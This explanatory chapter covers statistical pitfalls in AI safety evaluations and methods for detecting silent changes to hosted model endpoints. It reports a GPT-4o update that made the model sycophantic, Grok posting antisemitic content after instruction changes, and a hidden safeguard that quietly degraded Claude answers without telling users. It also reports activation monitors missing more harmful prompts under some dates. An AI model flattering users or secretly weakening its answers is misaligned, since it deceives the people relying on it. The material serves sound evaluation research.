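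In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested two small open models and versions of them that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on harmless data. They ran SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, five times on each model at a temperature of 0.7. The scores generally varied more after fine-tuning, sometimes enough that a single lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusion.

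The largest difference they describe comes from a separate experiment, in which they fine-tuned five copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds. The copies complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Random sampling alone would typically produce a spread of at most about 4.6 percentage points across five runs of 440 prompts at such rates, so the training probably contributed. A researcher who tests a defence that involves fine-tuning therefore needs several training runs as well as several test runs.

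### Refusals that change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how often models change their decision to refuse the same prompt. He sent 876 harmful prompts to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

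| Temperature | Prompts whose label changed within five responses (range over four models) | Single responses that differed from the majority label (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% to 12.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% to 17.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% to 20.1% | 7.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% to 23.6% | 9.7% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the responses for the first column, and Llama 3.1 70B graded those for the second. The two models gave the same label to 89% of the responses that both labelled.

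In Larsen's headline result, a single response misclassifies 7.5% of prompts (the discussion section still gives 7.6%). The 7.5% figure applies only to Llama 3.1 8B and pools all four temperatures, so it includes the effect of changing the temperature. The figures in the table are more relevant to most benchmarks, which use a single temperature. They may be slightly too low, because each single response also counts towards the majority it is compared with.

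"Misclassified" here means only that one response differs from the majority. On one request for harmful instructions, the model refused 3 times, gave 9 partial answers and complied fully 8 times. The majority label is "partial", but a user would get full compliance 40% of the time. The majority label is therefore less useful for estimating a violation rate than the share of responses that comply. Sampling one response per prompt also estimates the average rate without bias, so misclassifying 7.5% of prompts doesn't make the violation rate wrong by 7.5 points.

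Instability was greatest where the definition of harm is unclear. Larsen rated 89% of requests for copyrighted text as unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests. These shares are rough, because he sorted the prompts by keyword and the category figures imply more unstable prompts than the total he reports. The number of labels also affects how often prompts change label. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once in 20 responses, but only 11.4% did when partial answers counted as refusals.

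The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, so running the five seeds at temperature zero amounts to sending the same request five times. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

Some of the changed labels came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1 because Larsen had not set one. Qwen gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the grader labeled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts (5.8%). If it were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, the grader alone would change the label on about 51 of the 876 prompts, whereas Larsen observed 81 changes in total. The same check for Llama found inconsistent labels on one of 643 prompts, so nearly all of Llama's label changes probably came from differences in its responses.

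### Why most changes cancel out

Zhang and colleagues also repeated their tests of 7–8B open models, using greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. Most differences in wording don't affect the verdict, because a model can phrase the same refusal in different ways. The verdict usually changes only if the answers diverge near the point where the model either refuses or complies.

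The verdicts that do change tend to offset one another, since some go from refusal to compliance and others the opposite way. Let $f$ be the share of verdicts that differ between two runs of $n$ prompts. If the changes are independent and equally likely in either direction, the difference between the two violation rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{f/n}.$$

If 4.3% of verdicts change between runs, the refusal rate typically shifts by 2.1 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.7 points with 1,000. The shift is smaller than 4.3 points because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With 1,000 prompts, 43 changed verdicts typically leave a net change of about seven. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who repeated nine conditions with 100 harmful prompts each and found that the refusal rate never moved by more than 2 points. They caution that the cancellation is a property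 of their conditions and may not hold elsewhere.

Changes cancel out less when a test has few tasks and each takes many steps. *EnvPilot* (2026) tested an agent that sets up software environments, making about 30 calls to a model per task. At temperature zero, the full version completed 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks in three runs, and a reduced version completed 72, 70 and 67. A study that ran each version once could have reported that the full version was better by anywhere from 5 to 18 percentage points. The full version's results had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, about the same as if each task had independently had a 74% chance of success in every run. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that spread, and network delays or changes in the software environment may have contributed to it.

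Selecting prompts by their results also keeps changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose an evaluator finds 40 violations among 1,000 prompts and reruns only those 40. Their verdicts can change only from violation to no violation, so the second run will probably find fewer violations even if the system is the same. The evaluator could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the defence. Rerunning all 1,000 prompts avoids the problem, because new violations can offset the ones that disappear.

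Differences between runs also don't cancel out when a single violation in many attempts counts as a failure. A prompt that produces a violation in 2% of runs at temperature zero will look safe in most single tests, but has a 64% chance of producing at least one violation in 50 independent attempts. Using greedy decoding therefore doesn't justify counting repeated requests as a single attempt.

Finally, the formula assumes that nothing, such as a changed filter or a new model version, pushes many verdicts in the same direction.

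### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller's true-or-false example, introduced in the section on repeated attempts, shows why lowering the temperature may not give steadier results. Lowering it from 1 to 0 removes the variance among answers to the same question, which averaged 1/6, but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

With one answer per question, the total variance is therefore 1/4 at a temperature of either 0 or 1, so the evaluator gains nothing by lowering the temperature. With ten answers per question, the total variance falls to 1/10 at temperature 1 but stays at 1/4 at temperature 0, where all ten answers are the same. For 500 questions with ten answers each, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points at temperature 1 and 2.2 at temperature 0.

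Lowering the temperature can also introduce bias. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. The average score is 67% at a temperature of 1 but 75% at temperature zero, because three quarters of the questions have a chance above one half. The total variance for single answers falls from 2/9 to 3/16, but the score is 8 points too high as an estimate of performance at the original temperature.

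When a test has one-word answers and the endpoint returns token probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score. In the first example, this leaves only the variance of 1/12 and doesn't require changing the temperature. The method works less well for most safety tests, where the verdict depends on a whole response.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict for safety tests. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models complied with more harmful requests at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference. In Larsen's study, the share of fully compliant responses was lowest at a temperature of 1. He suggests that the responses may have become less coherent, which wouldn't make the models meaningfully safer.

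The exception is a product that always runs at temperature zero, because testing it at 1 would measure behaviour its users never see. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products because refusals are more consistent there, although consistency can also mean complying every time. If users can set the temperature, as they can on many APIs, testing at one temperature is not enough. Fraser and colleagues advise testing all the settings available to users, including extreme combinations.

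### What seeds and fingerprints can fix

A *seed* is a number that determines the random choices made during sampling. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the software uses the seed to generate a random adjustment to each token's score, then picks the token with the highest result. The same request with the same seed gives the same answer, even at a temperature above zero. If the serving software isn't deterministic, a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because a change in the batch can shift the scores and change which token ranks highest.

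An evaluator who wants ten separate responses to a prompt but sends the same seed each time may get ten copies of one response, which count as only one trial. Each repetition needs its own seed, and recording the seeds lets others try to reproduce the run.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, notes that commercial APIs don't guarantee identical outputs even at temperature zero, and lists batching, silent model updates and replaced kernels as causes. It repeats its experiments on a model with open weights, which helps readers separate the effects of the provider from those of the method.

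Some APIs have offered a seed setting and returned a *fingerprint*, a code that identifies the serving configuration. Some newer models reportedly accept only the default temperature, which would force evaluators to rely on repeated responses instead of greedy decoding. Because support for these settings differs between models and can change, evaluators should check the documentation for the exact model they are testing and run a short pilot. Sending 20 prompts ten times each, with every setting fixed, shows how often the text and the verdict change.

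A change in the fingerprint indicates that the provider has altered something. An unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence that two requests were processed the same way, because the batch size can vary between requests even when the configuration doesn't.

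## How a hosted endpoint changes without notice

The previous section covered variation in an unchanged system. A provider can also change the system behind an endpoint while keeping the endpoint's name. If the provider doesn't tell users, this is a *silent change*. The effects of batching largely cancel out over a large test, but a silent change can push many verdicts in one direction.

### The layers that can change

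Anthropic promises only that a snapshot's weights stay fixed, and the weights behind an alias can change. The table shows which layers this promise covers. Other providers may promise more or less.

| Layer | Does a snapshot name fix it? | How a change could move the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Further training makes the model more or less willing to comply |
| Hidden instructions | Not promised | One added line can cause or prevent refusals |
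| Filters | No | A looser filter lets more harmful prompts reach the model |
| Routing to another model | No | Some answers come from a model with a different violation rate |
| Numerical precision | Not promised | Rounding changes which token ranks first, sometimes at the start of a refusal |
| Serving software | No | A bug garbles responses or drops part of the conversation |
| Default settings | No, but the evaluator can often send the setting explicitly | A model that reasons for less time may judge requests differently |
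| Retirement | No, the name stops working or points to a successor | Nobody can repeat the original test |

Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful prompts and the model complies with a fifth of those that get through. The violation rate is 2%. If the provider loosens the filter to stop only 80%, and the model still complies with a fifth of the rest, the rate doubles to 4% even though the model's weights have not changed.

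### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known early evidence of change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared two dated versions of GPT-4. When asked whether certain numbers were prime, the March version answered 97.6% of the questions correctly and the June version only 2.4%, which looks like a severe loss of ability.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on such a test without doing any mathematics. Suppose the March version called 97.6% of numbers prime and the June version 2.4%, regardless of whether they were prime. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both versions would score 50%. The study therefore showed a large change in behaviour, but not that the model had lost an ability. Similarly, a model that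 refuses every request would get full marks on a safety test without harmless requests.

The study is also poor evidence of silent change, though people often cite it for that. OpenAI offered the two versions under different dated names, and neither had to change for their scores to differ. A user whose alias moved from the older version to the newer one would have seen the difference, but the comparison can't show when an alias moved or whether OpenAI announced it. To find a silent change, an evaluator has to send the same prompts to the *same* name at different times and rule out ordinary variation between runs.

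### Changes that providers have acknowledged

Providers' accounts are stronger evidence because a provider can see which layer changed, but they cover only the changes the provider noticed and chose to describe.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. An evaluator running tests throughout this period would have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt and then the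 old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

OpenAI's tests before the update launched had mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. So the violation rate for weapons requests could have stayed level that week while the rate of harmful encouragement rose. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT and doesn't show whether the update reached any model name on the API.

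**Anthropic, August and September 2025.** This case did affect API users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints to three overlapping faults:

- *Routing.* From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
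- *Serving software.* From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- *Numerical precision.* Two parts of the sampling software used different precision and could disagree about which token was most probable, so that token sometimes disappeared from consideration. A rewrite in late August was meant to fix this, but it exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

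Anthropic doesn't report whether any of these faults changed how often the models refused harmful requests, but the third could have. Suppose a model gives 98% of the probability to a token that begins a refusal. If the software drops that token, the answer has to start with a different one, which may begin a compliant answer.

The routing fault would have been hard to detect from an average violation rate. If misrouted requests had a violation rate of 4% and all others 2%, the overall rate in the worst hour would have been 2.3%. But misrouted requests were concentrated in particular conversations, because a user's follow-ups were likely to go to the same wrong server. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Two evaluators testing the same model in the same week could therefore have reached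 different systems.

xAI has attributed three episodes to changes in the instructions given to its chatbot Grok. In February 2025, an employee's unapproved change briefly led Grok to censor sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). On 14 May, another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

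The third change lasted 16 hours in July, and Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said that an update to other code had brought back outdated instructions. xAI found the lines responsible by removing lines and testing the result. They included an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. This happened two months after xAI began publishing its prompts, so a published prompt may not show everything the model receives. xAI's statements about the May and July changes concern the bot that replies to posts on the social network X, and they don't mention the API.

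Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in March and April 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It explained the change in the product, so this one wasn't silent, but most users kept the new default until Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added a system prompt line that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the line, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

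Anthropic reports that the changes did not affect the API, so an evaluator who sent prompts straight to it would not have seen them. But they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that developers use to build agents. The results of a safety test on an agent built with that kit could therefore have changed three times in seven weeks, even though the model stayed the same.

### When one name covers two models

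Some filters change which model answers. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed an entry as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)", meaning the system can pass requests to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 as risky cybersecurity work, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Flagged requests about biology or the development of frontier language models go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer from any model.

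This switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps but off on the API, and the setting can change a result considerably. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful prompts, the classifier flags 400, and the main model produces 6 violations on the other 600. With switching on, the second model answers the flagged 400 and produces 20 more violations.

| How the evaluator treats the flagged prompts | Violations | Violation rate |
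|---|---|---|
| Fallback off, refusals count as safe | 6 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Fallback on | 26 in 1,000 | 2.6% |
| Flagged prompts left out | 6 in 600 | 1.0% |

All three rates would appear under the name Claude Opus 5.5. The first two describe systems that someone could use. The third describes the main model on only the prompts that its filter lets through, which are probably easier to defend against. None of them is the main model's rate without the filter. The extra 20 violations may be less dangerous than violations by the main model, because Anthropic's fallback model is usually less capable.

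Even with the fallback on, the answer to a prompt can depend on traffic. Anthropic warns developers that the API returns the refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. If that happened to half of the flagged prompts in the example, the expected violation rate would fall from 2.6% to 1.6%.

When the classifier interrupts a response partway through, the final answer also depends on whether the program streams the response. If it does, the fallback model continues the text the main model began, and the grader reads an answer written by two models. Otherwise, the API discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again.

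Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing program, already handles part of this. It can switch the fallback on, and it records which model produced each response. But UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that the setting works only on Anthropic's own API. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms, Inspect ignores the setting and prints a warning, so the same test script would measure the first row of the table on those platforms and the second row on Anthropic's API.

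Handovers are uncommon in ordinary use. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions with Claude Fable 5, another of its models, involved no fallback. Safety evaluators can't rely on that figure, because their tests consist largely of the requests that trigger a fallback.

The boundary between the two models can also move. Anthropic continues to adjust its classifiers to reduce false alarms, and it considers "account trust signals". Organisations that pass its verification programmes can get less restricted access. An evaluator with a long-standing or verified account might therefore reach a more permissive system than someone with a new, unverified account who uses the same model name.

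Claude Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that users couldn't see, which applied to requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported from the system card that the model still answered these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it might have affected nearly every prompt in an evaluation of whether the model could speed up AI research.

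After protests, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. This wording implies that the earlier, hidden safeguard had also applied to API users. Anthropic had disclosed that safeguard in the system card, but individual responses weren't marked, and nobody outside Anthropic could later tell the weakened answers from the normal ones. Results from before and after the correction also describe different systems under the same name.

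### The date in the system prompt

A hidden part of the prompt can change every day without anyone editing it. Many open models come with a *chat template*, code that arranges the messages into the form the model reads, and the template often inserts the current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect of this date by running six open models on four capability benchmarks with greedy decoding, under nine dates between 2024 and 2026, with everything else fixed. Rerunning a test with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between runs with different dates came from the date.

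Changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between correct and incorrect across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Moving it by a single day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size did. The overall score moved much less, by a median of 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. They don't always cancel, and when the researchers searched the same three years for the most different pair of dates, they found two that changed one model's score on an instruction-following test by 24 points.

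A safety test used 786 attack prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. When rerun with that date, all 786 succeeded again. With each of eight other dates chosen at random, between 15% and 32% failed. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them, so changing the date seldom disabled an attack altogether.

These figures overstate the effect on a violation rate because the researchers reran only attacks that had already succeeded. As with the rerun violations in the previous section, these attacks could only succeed again or fail, so no new successes could offset the failures. Zahran and colleagues recognise that prompts selected because they succeeded may lie close to the line between refusal and compliance. We can't tell from their data whether the success rate over all attacks changed.

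They also tested 100 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, which they had not selected by outcome. No date between 2024 and 2026 made a statistically significant difference to any model's refusal rate on these requests. For the two models that reason before answering, a new date changed 10% to 14% of the outcomes, but processing the prompts in a different order on the same date changed 8% to 9%. With only 100 prompts per model, the test could have missed small shifts in the refusal rate.

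A filter with a fixed threshold can also be sensitive to the date. The researchers trained monitors that read Llama-3.2-3B's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. On the dates that changed the model's output most, mainly in mid-December and mid-January, the monitors missed between 3.7% and 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4%.

Zahran and colleagues ran all six models themselves, so their results don't show how much the date matters on a hosted endpoint. If a provider added the date to the prompt on its own servers, the same snapshot would receive a slightly different prompt each day, and evaluators could not hold that date constant or record it. Even in tests they control, evaluators rarely hold the date constant. None of the eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards that the researchers examined does so by default.

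### Why providers don't announce changes

Sometimes a provider can't announce a change because it doesn't know about it. Anthropic introduced its routing fault on 5 August 2025 but didn't start investigating until late that month, because the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. It published its report on 17 September. Other times, a provider considers the change too small to mention. OpenAI gave this reason for not announcing its April 2025 update, and has since promised to announce subtle updates to ChatGPT's models too.

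Speed is a better reason for making changes without notice. OpenAI was able to change its system prompt on a Sunday night, but restoring the old model took another day. If someone reports a working attack, a provider may be able to block it with a new filter rule long before it could retrain the model, and a notice period would leave the weakness open for longer. A detailed notice could also help attackers get around the fix.

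Anthropic gave a related reason for hiding a safeguard in Fable 5, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner with few false alarms. In the same statement, Anthropic called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

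Quick repairs are good for users but can distort an evaluation that is under way. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 trials and finds a violation rate of 10%, the provider then repairs a weakness, and the next 200 trials have a rate of 2%. The combined rate of 6% describes neither version of the system. If the evaluator tested one defence before the repair and another after it, the second would look better even if it did nothing. A hurried repair may also block only the reported prompts. Rerunning the published test would then show a large improvement, even though newly written prompts of the same kind still caused violations.

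Providers have a much stronger case for keeping the details of a fix secret than for withholding its date. If they announced that a filter had changed on a certain day, evaluators could separate the trials they ran before the change from those they ran after it. Attackers would learn little from the announcement, since they can already detect the change by resending an attack that used to work.

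## Detecting a change from outside

Outside evaluators have to detect unannounced changes from an endpoint's responses alone. Those responses vary even when nothing has changed, so evaluators have to show that responses from two dates differ by more than chance would explain.

Statisticians call this a *two-sample test*. The null hypothesis is that both sets of responses come from the same distribution, meaning that every possible response to each prompt has the same probability in both cases. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied two-sample testing to language model APIs. The reference responses can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date or, if the weights are public, from a copy of the model that the evaluator runs.

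### A permutation test

Suppose an evaluator sends one prompt four times on Monday and four times on Friday, and counts the words in each response. Monday's responses have 49, 52, 55 and 56 words, an average of 53. Friday's have 57, 58, 61 and 64, an average of 60.

If nothing changed, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight numbers into two groups of four are equally likely. Only the observed division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference of 7 words or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.03. With three responses per day, there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10. When there are too many divisions to list, a program uses a random sample of them.

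A *permutation test* like this works with any measure of difference and doesn't require normally distributed data. It does assume that, if the model hasn't changed, responses from the same day are no more alike than responses from different days. If all of Monday's requests reached one server and all of Friday's reached another, an ordinary difference between the servers could look like a change in the model. Spreading the requests over each day makes this less likely.

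### Comparing sampled text

Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. Their statistic, a form of *maximum mean discrepancy*, is the average number of matches within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the samples. If responses from the same date match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and responses from different dates at 17, the statistic before scaling is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. It should be close to zero if nothing has changed.

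The method was tested on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The altered versions stored their weights at lower precision (*quantization*) or added a hidden watermark to the text. With ten responses per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, but it was much lower for the mildest quantization.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models with the weights Meta had published, at a cost of under $1 per audit. Eleven differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision versions. At the 1% significance level they used, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

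Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the method was much weaker in some cases. Its power stayed below 20% for quantized versions of three smaller models. For two 70-billion-parameter models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the responses came from the quantized version. They also warn that differences in serving software can trigger the test even when the provider runs the advertised model.

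In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare the distributions of features such as sentiment and vocabulary in the text models generate. This can reveal a shift in tone that no single response would show, but they generated thousands of texts per model to do it. Testing many features also calls for a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni's.

### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

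Some endpoints also return *log-probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the most likely next tokens. These contain far more information than the token the model picks. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, an evaluator needs many sampled responses to notice the change, but can read it almost directly from the log-probabilities.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Batching makes the log-probabilities fluctuate, so they average each token's value over several requests. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for the averages of token $i$ in the two periods, and $m$ tokens in all, the statistic is

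$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

If three tokens' averages move by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, $S$ is 0.2. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in total. They fine-tuned the models, removed weights or added random noise, in steps from barely noticeable to severe. They mixed their requests with other traffic to reproduce the effect of batching, and compared three methods using ten responses per prompt from each model. The benchmark method used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

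| Method | Area under the ROC curve (95% interval) | Hourly monitoring, cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Log-probability tracking has a small lead over the benchmark, which five models are too few to confirm, but the difference in cost is very large. It could also detect some very small changes, such as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

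These costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one response per prompt each hour. Collecting ten new responses for every hourly test would cost ten times as much, which is still only $1.42 a year for log-probability tracking. A monitor can avoid the extra cost by reusing recent responses.

### What the live monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers, some for more than four months. Every hour, their program compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

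It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. Most of the endpoints served such models, but this doesn't fully explain the imbalance, since the OpenAI and xAI endpoints accounted for 9.7 of the 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring and only one of the changes.

Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of what had changed. They report asking some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

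The program found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years. If detectable changes occur independently, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The data are therefore compatible with a detectable change on each endpoint about every 2.3 years.

Even that limit may be too low, because endpoints from one provider share software and hardware. If every change affected all 19 endpoints at once, the data would amount to only about 4.4 months of observation, and the upper limit would be about eight changes a year.

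The limit also covers only large changes. For $S$ to reach 1.0, the tokens' probabilities must change by an average factor of about 2.7. Many of the benchmark's small alterations would probably not have triggered this alarm. A gradual rollout could also go undetected. If an update shifted the log-probabilities by 3 in total but reached users evenly over ten days, consecutive daily averages would differ by only about 0.3.

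### Prompts with two nearly tied tokens

Another method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only the first token of each response. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues first published it in February 2026, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

A simple case shows why near-ties are so sensitive. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by $\Delta$, then at temperature $T$ the leading token has a probability of

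$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change too small for any affordable test to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%. If one token already leads by a wide margin, a low temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model picks that token almost every time before and after the update.

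To find border inputs, the program sends many single-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs. Each later check collects three new responses per prompt and computes their *total variation distance* from the reference responses. When only two tokens are possible, this distance is the difference between one token's share of the new responses and its share of the reference responses.

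If a prompt gave "Yes" half the time and now gives it three times out of three, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged endpoint would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would give three identical answers by chance in only one of 1,024 checks.

B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, at $2.2 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how far they searched and whether they paid for the model's reasoning.

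They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different alarm rules and this one favoured cheap endpoints.

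### Fixed prompts compared by energy distance

Border inputs are specific to one model, so an evaluator may have to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a program that avoids this by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. It converts each short response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. For each prompt, it computes the *energy distance*, which is twice the average distance between embeddings from different dates, minus the average distances within each date. It adds up the energy distances for all prompts and runs a permutation test on the total.

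Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on a model they hosted themselves. The program detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They describe only a few examples, so these results don't give a detection rate.

In commercial monitoring, the program recorded a change at nearly every check of one provider's Kimi K2 endpoint in November 2025, while the developer's own endpoint never triggered an alarm. An endpoint that appears to change every few hours may be routing requests among several different machines. In another case, the provider Parasail confirmed that a hardware failure had forced it to switch machines.

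| Method | What the endpoint must provide | Requests per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Sampled text | 250 | Misses small or partial changes |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1, compared with recent ones | Many endpoints don't return them |
| B3IT | A very low temperature and a visible first token | 15 | Some endpoints have no known border inputs |
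| Stability Monitor | Sampled text | 800 | Hourly checks take 7 million requests a year |

### False alarms under continuous testing

An evaluator who runs a test at the 5% level every hour on an unchanged endpoint should expect 438 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.05). When successive checks reuse some of the same responses, the alarms cluster, but their average number stays the same. A test with a high AUC can still raise this many false alarms, because AUC averages performance over all thresholds, while an hourly monitor can use only very strict ones.

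A common way to detect a change is to repeat a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window whenever a new result arrives. When Li (2026) tried this on hosted graders in *Who Drifted*, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

The Bonferroni correction would divide 5% by 8,760, giving a threshold of about 0.000006. A permutation test with ten responses on each side can't reach that threshold. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 responses into two equal groups, and swapping the two groups always gives an equally extreme difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011.

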